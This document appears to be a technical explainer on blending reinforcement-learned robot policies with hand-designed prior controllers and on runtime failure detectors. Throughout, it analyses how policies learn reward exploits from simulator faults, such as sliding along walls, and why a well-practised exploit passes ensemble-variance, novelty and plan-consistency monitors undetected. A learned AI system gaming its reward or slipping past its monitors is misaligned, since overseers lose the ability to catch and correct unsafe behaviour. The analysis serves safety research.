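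This limit does not end at a set time and can tighten again. In one test, Rana and colleagues trained an agent until its performance levelled off, then moved it to a new arena after 390,000 steps. The ensemble's uncertainty rose, the prior controller regained influence, and performance dropped towards the prior controller's level before recovering. The method is weakest at the start, when the untrained networks output values near zero and so appear to agree, though they found that this passed after a few updates. A well-practised exploit is a more lasting problem, because once the ensemble agrees on it, the prior controller has almost no influence.

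### What the limits cost

In 2021 Rana and colleagues compared all five methods on two simulated tasks, training each with ten random seeds. One was the navigation task, and in the other a seven-joint arm had to reach a target while keeping its manipulability high, meaning its hand could still move easily in any direction. The arm's prior controller drove the hand straight to the target regardless of manipulability. The percentages are the greatest improvements over the prior controller's performance.

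| Method | What limits divergence | When the limit ends | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCF | Relative uncertainty | Fades as the ensemble becomes certain | 116% | 282% |
| MCF | Gate α | When α reaches 0 | 109% | 229% |
| Residual learning | Range of the correction | Never | 95% | 110% |
| CORE-RL | Weight based on prediction error | Fades as predictions improve | 42% | Did not learn |
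| KL penalty | Price β | Only if β falls to 0 | 21% | Did not learn |

The tightest constraints removed most of the improvement. In a navigation test with a fixed start and goal, CORE-RL and the KL penalty kept the agent close to the prior controller's path. Both methods led to fewer collisions on average than the other baselines, but produced worse final policies. Residual learning did nearly as well as MCF in navigation but less than half as well in reaching. Rana and colleagues suspect that a residual correction cannot make the changes needed when the prior controller is far from optimal.

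BCF had no collisions in that test and also improved most, so it seems to avoid the trade-off. But the test had only one start and one goal, and collisions counted as failures. Exploits earn reward, so a method that avoids penalised accidents may still learn to exploit a training fault.

The constraint may not be the only cause of the low scores of CORE-RL and the KL penalty. If most of the training data comes from the prior controller, the learning algorithm has to estimate the value of the policy's own actions from little data, and errors in those estimates can destabilise training. Rana and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the poor results in reaching.

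The percentages also depend on how performance is defined. The arm received a reward of 1 for each step at the target and a reward equal to its manipulability for every other step, which averaged about 0.06 under the prior controller. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps even if the arm reached the target early. The policy trained with BCF raised average manipulability in simulation by about 50%, from 0.0633 to 0.0949. If performance means return, most of the 282% probably reflects more time spent at the target.

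In a separate experiment, Rana and colleagues varied the tightness of BCF by fixing the prior controller's standard deviation, σ_ψ, at different values for both speed and turn, then training on the navigation task. Values from 0.5 to 1 worked best, and the agent did not learn at all with low values or with values above 1. The formula for the prior controller's share of the mean shows why. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.5, a σ_ψ of 0.1 gives the prior controller 96% of the mean, so the robot hardly tries the policy's actions. A σ_ψ of 2 leaves the prior controller 6%, which is too little to guide exploration.

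Widening the prior controller's distribution so that the policy can learn better routes also allows larger divergences from the controller. Suppose that training samples turns from a Gaussian centred on the controller's turn of +0.6. A turn of −0.6 or lower occurs about once in 30,000 samples at a standard deviation of 0.3, but in 0.8% of samples at 0.5 and 11.5% at 1. Rana and colleagues say that the width of this distribution sets the region the agent can explore. The agent can learn an optimal route only if the route lies inside that region, and widening the region to include it may also include an exploit.

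### Whether guided exploration prevents exploits

In the 2020 paper, Rana and colleagues claimed that biasing exploration towards the prior controller's path "mitigates the exploitation of unwanted behaviours" that are common in random exploration. This is plausible early in training, when the robot is very unlikely to find by chance an exploit that requires actions far from the prior controller's.

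In the experiments, guided agents learned shorter paths than unguided ones, and exploration stayed near the prior controller's route. A version without the gate quickly settled at about the prior controller's performance. None of the experiments included a known simulator fault or counted exploits.

Making an exploit rarer at the start may only delay it. Under the simple learning rule used earlier, a policy that started by sliding along the wall in 1% of episodes took 23 rounds of training to do so in half of them. If guidance reduces the starting rate to 0.001%, the policy takes 58 rounds. The protection lasts only if the agent never tries the exploit, or if every small change to a good policy lowers the return, so that training cannot reach the exploit gradually.

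A poor prior controller can lead the agent towards a fault. In 2021 the group trained BCF with a controller that headed straight for the goal and could not avoid obstacles. The agent still learned to outperform it, so the method tolerates a weak prior controller. But in a simulator that allowed sliding, such a controller would push the robot against the walls from the first episode.

The real-robot tests give only indirect evidence. The 2020 policy that collided when it ran alone had trained with the gate, so guided training had not made it behave like the prior controller everywhere. To test the claim directly, researchers could train a policy with each method while wall-sliding is on, then compare each policy's scores with sliding on and off, as Kadian and colleagues did for ordinary navigation policies.

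### Bounded corrections to pretrained policies

Most residual learning in 2025 and 2026 starts from a base policy, a network trained to imitate human demonstrations, instead of a hand-designed prior controller. Researchers freeze the base policy and train a smaller network to correct it. Because the base policy was not trained to maximise return, nothing in its training favoured exploiting a reward, but unlike a prior controller, it can't be assumed to be cautious.

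These methods usually restrict the correction much more than the 2019 robot did. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, write the action as

a = a_base + λa_res,

where λ is typically about 0.1. If a_res lies between −1 and 1 and the base action is a turn of +0.6, the robot can only choose turns from 0.5 to 0.7. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) bounds the correction with a tanh function and then scales it by λ, so that it cannot completely override the pretrained action. Its λ is tuned by experiment to balance success against fidelity to the base policy. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes setting the bound in explicit physical units and passing the result through a fixed layer of execution constraints.

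A method can also limit when the policy is corrected and in which direction. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a person nudges the robot with a handheld controller when the base policy starts to go wrong. The method learns when to switch corrections on from the timing of these nudges, and it limits the corrections to combinations of joint movements drawn from the human examples. *Res-HIL* also uses human interventions to identify useful corrections. Such a system would find it hard to produce an exploit that needs an unusual movement, or a good solution that no person had demonstrated. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates to target exploration, which narrows the search without itself bounding the final correction.

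*CANDO* (2026) contrasts all these corrections with noise-space steering. Some base policies turn random noise into an action, and steering trains a second network to choose the noise. The resulting action is still one the base policy could generate on its own, though not necessarily often.

A tight bound does not always limit improvement much. Ma and colleagues reached near-perfect success on their simulated manipulation tasks with small corrections, because the base policies were already competent and mainly lacked precision. The small λ did make learning harder, because the critic, the network that estimates returns, takes the summed action as input and has difficulty detecting the effect of such a small part of it. Normalising the signals inside the critic roughly doubled its sensitivity to the correction, and one form of normalisation worked well across the full range of λ the group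 tried.

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained corrections to a base policy directly on a real humanoid robot. Success at picking up a woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after about 15 minutes of robot practice, and success at handing over a package rose from 23% to 64% after 76 minutes. Simulator faults cannot affect this training, and a human operator marked each success. Ankile and colleagues observed that policies trained without the base policy became faster but too aggressive for real-world use. They call the base policy an implicit safety constraint, but did not measure this effect separately. They acknowledge that the method cannot discover strategies fundamentally different from those in the base policy.

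Bounding each action does not bound where the robot ends up. A constant correction of −0.1 radians per second turns a robot by one radian in ten seconds if nothing opposes it. With a feedback controller that steers back at 0.5 radians per second for every radian of error, the heading settles 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, off course. That could still be enough to bring the robot into contact with a wall that the simulator lets it slide along.

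Small corrections can also matter a great deal at a single step. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,024 state-action pairs partway through training on a peg-insertion task. The corrected actions were almost indistinguishable from the base policy's, but the critic's value estimates for the two clearly differed. In this case the difference reflected better insertion. A simulator with faulty contact physics could reward an equally small correction for the wrong reason, and the two controllers' actions would still look almost the same.

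## What happens when both controllers are confident and disagree

After training, the robot still has both controllers and must turn their two proposals into one command at every step. MCF and BCF blend the proposals according to each controller's uncertainty. The 2019 system randomly either applies the learned correction in full or drops it, with odds that depend on the uncertainty. None of these systems treats a large gap between the two proposals as a warning. When both controllers are confident and disagree, the outcome therefore depends on variances that may have little to do with which controller is right.

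### How fusion computes the command

MCF handles speed and turn separately, in the same way. Each of the N networks in the ensemble receives the state and outputs its mean action μₙ. The software summarises these means as one Gaussian, with

μ_π = (1/N) Σ μₙ and σ_π² = Var(μ₁, …, μ_N).

For the prior controller, the software takes the mean μ_ψ and the variance σ_mc² of the commands that result from simulated laser noise. Rana and colleagues found that in most states the noise of their laser hardly changed these commands. The resulting variance was so low that the policy would have had little effect on the robot, so they imposed a minimum:

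σ_ψ² = max(σ_mc², C), with C = 0.2.

They chose 0.2 by experiment. In most states, σ_ψ² is therefore constant, and the balance between the two controllers depends only on how much the networks in the ensemble differ.

The software then multiplies the two Gaussians and rescales the product so that its total probability is 1. The result is another Gaussian. Its mean μ_φ follows the formula given earlier for BCF, so the prior controller's share is σ_π²/(σ_ψ² + σ_π²). Its variance is

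σ_φ² = σ_π²σ_ψ²/(σ_ψ² + σ_π²).

The robot draws its command at random from this fused Gaussian and repeats the whole calculation at the next step.

Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, a workshop paper on BCF, use the same fusion formulas but a different variance for the policy. Each network outputs a variance σₘ² as well as a mean, and BCF includes both:

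σ_π² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ_π²,

where M is the number of networks. This equals the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their means. The extra term keeps the policy's distribution from shrinking to a single action once the networks converge, so that the agent goes on exploring.

### Three outcomes in the corridor

In the corridor example, the prior controller proposes a turn of +0.6, away from the wall, and the learned policy proposes −0.6, towards it. The table shows three illustrative ensembles of five networks. All three have the same average turn, −0.6, but different variances, and the prior controller's variance is at its minimum of 0.2. (The variances divide by four, one less than the number of networks.)

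| Turns proposed by the five networks | σ_π² | Prior controller's share | Fused turn | Fused standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1, −1, +1 | 0.8 | 80% | +0.36 | 0.40 |
| −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, +0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0.32 |
| −0.7, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.01 | 5% | −0.54 | 0.10 |

With a variance of 0.8, fusion protects the robot. About 18% of the individual commands still point towards the wall, because the robot samples them at random, but over many steps the average turn is away from it. With a variance of 0.2, the two commands cancel and the robot drives straight. With a variance of 0.01, the robot steers towards the wall almost as sharply as if the policy were running alone.

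An exploit is most likely to produce the low-variance case, since networks trained in the same faulty simulator may all learn the same behaviour. Fusion then offers almost no protection, partly because of the minimum C. Suppose sensor noise alone gives the prior controller a variance of 0.001. Without the minimum, it would get 91% of the weight in the mean, and the fused turn would be +0.49. The minimum raises its variance to 0.2, which changes the fused turn to −0.54.

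Removing the minimum would not solve the problem, because the prior controller would then outweigh the policy in nearly every state. Rana and colleagues suggest letting the user tune the minimum at deployment, since a smaller value makes the behaviour more conservative and a larger one gives the policy more influence. To keep the fused turn from pointing at the wall in the low-variance case, C would have to be 0.01 or less. The prior controller would then have at least half the influence wherever the ensemble's variance was 0.01, including states where the policy had found a better route.

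BCF's extra variance term makes the result less extreme but does not remove this difficulty. If each network in the low-variance case also has its own standard deviation of 0.3, σ_π² rises to about 0.1 and the fused turn is about −0.2. But the networks' own spread partly reflects a training objective that rewards varied actions, so it does not show whether the behaviour depends on a simulator fault. The added variance would pull a good shortcut back towards the prior controller by the same amount.

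Blending with a fixed weight would avoid relying on the ensemble. Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, tried this on a simulated car travelling at 15 metres per second. The prior controller was model predictive control, which uses a model of the vehicle to plan the next 15 steering commands and carries out the first. Tatari selected the weight on an ordinary task, recovering from a small offset from the lane. The learned policy's tracking error on this task was 41% lower than the prior controller's, and the selected weight gave it 12/13 of the command.

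The same weight applies when the policy goes wrong. The steering range is ±0.4 radians. If the policy steers fully to the wrong side and the prior controller fully to the other, the blended command is

(1/13)(0.4) + (12/13)(−0.4) = −0.34 radians.

Tatari found that blending weakens such failures but cannot prevent them. The failures arose at the edge of the training distribution, so they did not involve exploits. They still show that including the prior controller in every command guarantees very little if its share is small.

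### Why the fused output looks confident

The fused variance σ_φ² depends on the two controllers' variances but not on their means. If both variances are 0.2, the fused variance is 0.1 whether the controllers propose +0.6 and +0.5 or +0.6 and −0.6. It is always lower than either controller's variance. In the table, the fused standard deviation is smallest in the low-variance case, where the robot steers into the wall, so a monitor that used only this number would rate that command the most reliable of the three.

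This behaviour makes sense for the problem the formula solves, which is combining independent, noisy estimates of a single quantity. If two good thermometers read 20.0 and 20.2 degrees, their average is more reliable than either reading. But if they read 20 and 30 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula returns 25 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.07, whereas a person would conclude that one of the thermometers was broken.

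The derivation by Rana and colleagues assumes that the two controllers' outputs are statistically independent for a given action. That is doubtful, since both controllers read the same laser and the policy learned from experience that the prior controller had guided. But the problem would remain even with full independence, because the formula treats both variances as accurate and cannot represent the possibility that a confident controller is wrong. The raw product of the two Gaussians shrinks as their means move apart, but the rescaling step removes this evidence of disagreement.

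### Stagnation and unsafe averaging

Rana and colleagues warned of stagnation in 2020 but did not define it. The cancelled commands in the table suggest that it means the robot gets stuck because the two controllers' commands cancel out. The effect is clearest for speed. If the policy commands reverse at −0.6, the prior controller commands forward at +0.6, and their variances are equal, the average speed is zero. The robot jitters on the spot and the laser scan hardly changes, so the controllers issue much the same commands at the next step.

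With C at 0.2, the fused command lies within 0.1 of zero only if σ_π² is between about 0.14 and 0.28. These ensemble variances are fairly high, corresponding to standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A policy that is confident in the ordinary sense has a much lower variance, so the robot follows it. The limitation the group described would occur if both variances were equally low, which their own minimum usually prevents. With a well-practised exploit, the more likely failure in MCF is that the robot carries it out.

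Rana and colleagues described a limitation in 2021 that arises in states with more than one good action. An average of two safe actions is sure to be safe only if every action between them is also safe. Suppose a pillar is straight ahead of the robot, and any turn above +0.4 or below −0.4 avoids it. The prior controller proposes +0.6 and the policy proposes −0.6, both of which are safe. With equal variances, the combined command is 0, and the robot drives into the pillar.

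In the corridor, by contrast, one of the two commands is wrong. Driving straight on is better than turning into the wall, and may even be acceptable for a moment. The robot needs a reason to reject one controller there, whereas at the pillar it only needs to pick either one.

A mixture of Gaussians, which the group proposed in 2021, would help at the pillar. It adds the distributions instead of multiplying them:

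p(a|s) = wπ(a|s) + (1 − w)ψ(a|s),

where w is the weight given to the policy. With w = 0.5 and both variances at 0.2, the mixture has two peaks, one near each proposal. Its variance is

0.2 + w(1 − w)(1.2)² = 0.56,

compared with 0.1 for the fused Gaussian. The conflict therefore remains visible in the output. The software still has to choose a peak, however, and the mixture supplies no basis for that choice except w. Equal weights would send the robot towards the wall half the time. If w depended on the variances in the same way as the fused mean, the policy would receive a weight of 95% in the low-variance case.

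Drawing a new action at every step would also bring the averaging back. The workshop paper's robots received 100 commands a second. If half were near +0.6 and half near −0.6, a heavy robot could not follow each one and would move roughly as if the turn were zero. To get past the pillar, it would have to keep to one peak long enough to clear it.

Switching between whole controllers can fail even when the switch has good information. *SAC-MoE* (2025) trained two driving policies separately, each for a different version of a simulated vehicle's dynamics, then placed both versions in different parts of one workspace. A switching policy chose between the two using an oracle, which supplied information a real vehicle would not have. It still earned a lower return than one of the policies running alone. In the worst case, the vehicle got stuck oscillating at a boundary between regions as the two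 policies issued conflicting commands. Each policy was suited to its own region, so the failure came from the switching rather than from a policy exploiting a training fault.

### The 2019 switching rule

The earliest of the three systems does not average. Rana and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of its learned correction using dropout, which switches off a random part of a network each time it runs. They trained with a dropout ratio of 0.2, so about a fifth of the affected units are off on any pass. At deployment, the software runs the network 100 times on the same state and computes the mean and variance of the corrections, which requires only one trained network instead of an ensemble.

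The robot then executes the prior controller's action alone with probability

ε = max(σ_δv², σ_δω²),

where σ_δv² and σ_δω² are the variances of the corrections to speed and turn. Otherwise it executes the prior controller's action plus the mean correction. Each correction lies between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1 and can serve as a probability. Rana and colleagues chose a random rule because a fixed threshold is hard to determine in advance. Taking the larger of the two variances means that doubt about speed alone can also remove the correction to the turn.

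The rule does not depend on the size of the mean correction. In the corridor, suppose the network adds −0.8 to the prior controller's +0.6, which gives a turn of −0.2, towards the wall. If the variance is 0.01, the robot falls back to the prior controller in 1% of steps and turns towards the wall in the other 99%. A harmless correction of −0.1 with the same variance would also be removed in 1% of steps. Even with a variance of 0.2, the robot falls back in only 20% of steps, and the average turn is still slightly towards the wall, at −0.04.

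MCF would give zero at that variance, so for moderate uncertainty the two rules have similar average effects, but they produce different motion. The 2019 robot can jump from +0.6 to −0.2 and back within a few steps, and the group's workshop paper criticised the resulting "noisy control signals". Fusion changes the balance smoothly as the variance changes. However, it can execute a compromise that neither controller would have chosen, which the switching rule never does. This can happen even when the two commands do not cancel, because fusion treats speed and turn separately. If the ensemble has low variance for speed but high variance for turn, the robot may combine the policy's reversing with the prior controller's steering.

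### Results in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, the switching rule helped most in arenas that the 2019 network had not encountered. The robot reached the goal in 93% of runs, compared with 87% when Rana and colleagues left the correction on throughout and 80% when they used the prior controller alone. It took 74 steps on average, compared with 62 and 95 respectively. The gain in reliability may rest on very few runs, because every success rate in that comparison is a multiple of 1/15, allowing for rounding. If each condition had 15 runs, switching produced one more success than leaving the correction on.

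MCF also did better than either the policy or the prior controller alone. In the arenas used for training, it scored 0.965 on SPL, 0.019 above the policy. In a new arena, it scored 0.728, 0.062 above the prior controller, and was also the fastest, at 227 steps. SPL values from this simulator call for some caution, because in 2019 the group reported an SPL of 0.887 for a controller that succeeded in only 86.7% of runs, and SPL as usually defined cannot exceed the success rate.

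These simulated tests could not have revealed an exploit of the simulator's physics. The new arenas had different layouts but used the same software, so any collision fault that helped the policy in training would also have helped it in the test. Only the trials on real robots could expose such a fault.

Each study included two routes through a cluttered office building, one with obstacles, tight turns and moving people, and the other with narrow corridors. The table shows how long the robot took on each route, or a failure if it did not finish. The last column shows the results for the navigation planner supplied with ROS, a widely used set of robot software.

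| Study and route | Prior controller alone | Policy alone | Combined system | ROS planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, obstacles | 256 s | Failed | 211 s | Failed |
| 2019, corridors | 422 s | Failed | 223 s | 191 s |
| 2020 (MCF), obstacles | 271 s | Failed | 184 s | 154 s |
| 2020 (MCF), corridors | 148 s | Failed | 131 s | 153 s |
| 2021 (BCF), obstacles | 274 s | Failed | 135 s | 263 s |
| 2021 (BCF), corridors | 277 s | Failed | 117 s | 258 s |

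The policy failed on every route when it ran alone, and the combined system finished every route faster than the prior controller. BCF saved the most time, 51% and 58%, but the studies used different routes, and the 2021 study used a different robot, so the table cannot be used to rank the three methods. There is one time per route and no measure of spread. On the 2019 corridor route, the combined system finished sooner but drove farther, 46.3 metres compared with the prior controller's 32.5.

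The paths also show when each controller had more influence. Where the 2020 policy had crashed on its own, the ensemble's variance rose, which moved the fused distribution towards the prior controller, and the robot got through. Where the variance was low, the policy dominated and reduced the prior controller's oscillation. Rana and colleagues reported the same pattern for BCF. The trials included no known case in which the policy was both confident and wrong.

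The high variance at the crash site supports the group's explanation that the lone policy failed because it generalised poorly. The results are good evidence that fusion and switching help in unfamiliar states, but they do not test exploits. Researchers could test those by training an ensemble in a simulator with a known fault, such as wall-sliding, and running the fused controller where the fault is absent. If the networks agreed closely on sliding, the formula predicts that the fused robot would hit the same walls as the policy alone.

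The 2021 work also included the reaching task on a real arm. The networks were trained on targets in one part of the arm's workspace and tested on targets from all of it.

| Controller | Average manipulability | Manipulability at the end | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior controller | 0.0629 | 0.0658 | 98.2% |
| Policy alone | 0.0803 | 0.0781 | 78.6% |
| BCF | 0.0836 | 0.0889 | 98.2% |

BCF matched the prior controller's success rate and raised average manipulability by 33%, compared with an increase of about 50% in simulation. It is unclear how many attempts the success rates are based on. Rana and colleagues mention ten targets, but one attempt at each could not produce a success rate of 98.2%.

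They also plotted individual movements towards three targets inside the training region and three outside it. The policy alone failed to reach any of the three outside, often because the arm hit itself or moved erratically. The ensemble's variance was higher there, so BCF followed the prior controller closely and reached all three, with some loss of manipulability. The variance was also high at the start of movements inside the training region, but fell soon after the arm began to move. They attribute this to there being several good paths to the target at first, with the networks choosing different ones. If that is right, the ensemble's variance can rise in a familiar state just because several actions are good, and BCF then needlessly shifts control towards the slower or less capable controller.

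## Uncertainty and novelty as warning signals

The fused controllers used the ensemble's variance to weigh two commands against each other. A monitor can use the same variance as an alarm, with the robot falling back to the prior controller when it passes a threshold. Other signals that could trigger the fallback differ in how much computation they need and which policies they suit, but nearly all measure either how familiar the current state is or how firmly the policy has settled on an action. Both kinds are likely to miss an exploit that the policy has practised thousands of times, because the state will be familiar and the policy will be settled on its action.

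### What each signal computes

The variance that BCF computes for its ten networks, given earlier, is the sum of two parts:

σ_π² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ_π)².

Only the second part, the variance of the networks' means, depends on how far they disagree.

Suppose six networks in the corridor propose a turn of −0.6, towards the wall, and four propose +0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first part is 0.09. The mean turn is −0.12, so the second part is 0.35 and the total is 0.44. If all ten propose −0.6 with the same standard deviation, the second part is zero and the total is 0.09. But if their standard deviations are 0.66, the total is again 0.44, even though they agree. A monitor for epistemic uncertainty should therefore use the second part alone, as MCF did.

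An ensemble of ten needs roughly ten times the computation of a single policy, both in training and at every step. Dropout, which the 2019 system used, takes less computation to train but not to run. The 2021 robots received 100 commands a second, so 100 dropout passes per command would mean 10,000 network evaluations a second, compared with 1,000 for the ensemble. The passes are also more alike than separately trained networks, because each uses part of the same set of weights. Rana and colleagues listed estimates faster than these sampling methods as future work.

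Novelty scores measure how far the current state lies from earlier experience, without using the policy's output. The direct method is to store the training states and measure the distance to the nearest one. García and Fernández used a distance-based estimate to switch between a learned policy and a safe baseline controller, which is similar to the fallback considered here. Rana and colleagues warned that such abrupt switching can make a real robot jittery. A change in lighting alters almost every pixel of a camera image, so recent detectors compare compressed features instead.

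Random network distillation avoids storing the states. One network, g, has random weights that never change, and a second, f, learns to reproduce g's output on familiar states. The score is the size of f's error,

‖f(s) − g(s)‖,

which is small where f has practised and usually larger elsewhere. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use this score in a detector called FIPER and cite earlier work in which it outperformed both ensembles and dropout. A second detector, FAIL-Detect, comes from Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* They left ensembles out of their comparison for the same reason and because of the computing cost. Their preferred score, logpZO, uses a network that transforms familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far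 from the centre of that noise, and the squared distance is the score.

Another kind of signal compares successive plans. Some policies output a sequence of future actions, execute the first few and then plan again, so two consecutive plans overlap. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called STAC that samples many plans at each step and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed:

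η_t = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_t,

where each D is the statistical distance between one batch of plans and the next. STAC raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. A policy that swings between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high score quickly. The networks in MCF and BCF output one action at a time, so they produce no overlap to compare.

Comparing whole distributions matters because a good policy may have several good options. For the same reason, Römer and colleagues use entropy instead of variance to measure the spread of plans at a single moment. Suppose that half of the sampled turns lie close to −0.6 and half close to +0.6. The variance is 0.36. If the turns spread evenly from −1 to 1, the policy has no clear plan, but the variance is almost the same, at 0.33. Sorting the turns into ten bins gives an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 in the first case and ln 10 = 2.30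 in the second. Entropy might help with the 2021 arm, whose ensemble variance was high at the start of familiar movements, probably because several paths were good.

### Why a practised exploit can pass every test

If all the networks in the ensemble have learned to slide along the corridor wall, their means agree. Dropout variance should also be low, because the network learned the manoeuvre with units missing. The nearest training state is very close to the current one. A policy that planned several steps ahead would keep producing the same plan, towards the wall. All four warning signals are therefore low, as they would be for a well-practised turn in the right direction.

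This is an inference from how the signals work, and the detector experiments described below do not test it. It also depends on every network having learned the exploit, which may not happen. If each of ten independently trained networks has a 50% chance of learning to slide, all ten learn it in about one ensemble in a thousand. Most of the other ensembles contain several networks that steer away from the wall, so their variance is high. If the chance is 95%, all ten learn it in 60% of ensembles. Exploits that are easy to find and earn a lot of reward are therefore the hardest to detect by disagreement. The three policies that Kadian and colleagues trained with wall-sliding on lost nearly half their average score with it off, which suggests that separate training runs can learn the same exploit.

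Rana and colleagues trained all ten networks in BCF from one shared replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards from which the training algorithm draws batches. If the robot slides along a wall in one episode, the record can appear in the batches of all ten networks, so they can all learn from a single discovery. The group found that different starting weights and batches gave the ensemble enough variation. That is believable for states where the buffer holds little data, which is where BCF needs the variation, but all ten networks learn from the same rewards in states where the buffer holds a lot.

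Training each network in a different physics engine would restore some independence, since two engines are unlikely to have the same bug. But the engines can still share a deliberate design choice, such as letting objects slide along walls.

Networks can also agree because they have learned nothing yet. This sometimes made BCF's ensemble understate its uncertainty early in training, and Rana and colleagues suggested randomised prior functions, a technique from Osband and colleagues, as a remedy. (This "prior" is a random function and has nothing to do with the prior controller.) Each trainable network gets a partner with fixed random weights, and the software adds the two outputs together:

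μₘ(s) = fₘ(s) + pₘ(s),

where f is the trainable network and p its fixed partner. Suppose two untrained networks output 0.01 and −0.02, which looks like close agreement. If their partners output +0.7 and −0.5, the sums are 0.71 and −0.52, and the disagreement is plain. With training, each network learns to compensate for its own partner, so the sums converge in states that the agent has visited often and stay apart elsewhere.

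Rana and colleagues did not test the remedy. It would make the ensemble a better measure of missing experience, but it would not reveal an exploit the policy has practised, because the networks have had ample training to compensate for their partners in the states where the exploit occurs.

Most recent detectors also treat novelty as a sign of failure, which works for imitation learning. Xu and colleagues explain that the training data consist of successful demonstrations, so a failed run is out of distribution. Novelty is a less reliable sign in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error also crashes, stalls and discovers exploits during training. A state can therefore be familiar to the policy and still be one that a real robot should avoid.

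### What recent detectors achieved

The published detection rates for STAC, FAIL-Detect and FIPER all come from policies that imitate demonstrations. These policies have no reward to exploit, so the rates measure how well the signals detect ordinary failures. Römer and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a direction for future work. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence here still comes from Rana and colleagues, whose ensembles became more uncertain in unfamiliar places where the policy on its own failed.

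Agia's full system, Sentinel (2024), divides failures into two types. In an erratic failure, which STAC is designed to detect, the policy keeps changing its plan. In a task-progression failure, the policy acts consistently but doesn't accomplish the task, for example by placing an object firmly in the wrong spot. In simulated tasks where altered conditions produced mainly task-progression failures, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. They were caused by unfamiliar object sizes and positions, not exploits, but they resemble a confident exploit because the policy was wrong without showing the indecision that STAC relies on.

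To catch the rest, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a large network that answers written questions about images. It sends the model a video of the run so far and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. Adding this check raised the detection rate from 44% to 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. The check works because it compares the robot's behaviour with the task, which neither a variance nor a novelty score does.

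The table shows how Sentinel's components and FIPER performed. A false alarm is an alarm during a run in which the policy would have succeeded. The FIPER rows are averages over three simulated and two real tasks, and their times are fractions of the maximum run length.

| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box in simulation | 99% | 6% | 7.2 s with ordinary boxes, 14.7 s with altered ones |
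| STAC, pushing a real chair | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| STAC and video check, pushing a real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FIPER, both signals, loose thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER, both signals, strict thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| FIPER, either signal, loose thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The chair results rest on only ten failed and ten successful runs, so one run changes a rate by ten percentage points.

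Agia's comparisons also show that simpler signals can miss failures or raise false alarms. The variance of the policy's sampled actions caught only 26% of the box-closing failures. The policy still succeeded in 41% of the runs with altered boxes, but a novelty score based on image features raised an alarm in every one of those successes, because it detected the change in the boxes even when the policy could handle it.

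To avoid flagging harmless novelty, FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar, according to random network distillation, and the sampled plans have high entropy. Römer and colleagues add up each score over a window of recent steps, because single-step scores flagged most of the successful runs. In the last row of the table, where either condition is enough, the detector catches every failure but also flags nearly every success. Requiring both is a sensible way to ignore unfamiliar states that the policy can handle. It makes no difference for a practised exploit, which meets neither condition because the state is familiar and the sampled plans have low entropy.

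STAC's results vary between studies. On a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Römer and colleagues used Sentinel's data for the altered blocks in the same task and measured 71%. They averaged over ten threshold settings, whereas Agia used one, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues found that STAC was slower to raise alarms than most alternatives in simulation. Its alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished.

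Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. The best score in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Someone deploying the detector has to pick one score in advance, so they should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The logpZO score was the most reliable overall. In simulation, thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked when a camera was moved by 10 centimetres partway through each run. On the real robot, thresholds set the same way sometimes flagged almost every successful run that began with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms were partly justified.

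*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on both failed and successful runs. The detector monitors vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It uses the model's internal features to compute a single number for the likelihood of failure. On tasks the detector was not trained on, both in simulation and on real robots, *SAFE* reports a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than the detectors it was compared with. The monitored models, including OpenVLA and π0, learn mainly from demonstrations.

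Training a detector on past failures is a promising way to catch exploits, because an action can resemble earlier failures even when it is familiar and the policy is confident in it. However, a simulator that permits wall-sliding would label those runs as successes, so the detector would learn to accept them. The detector would need examples of wall-sliding failing on the real robot.

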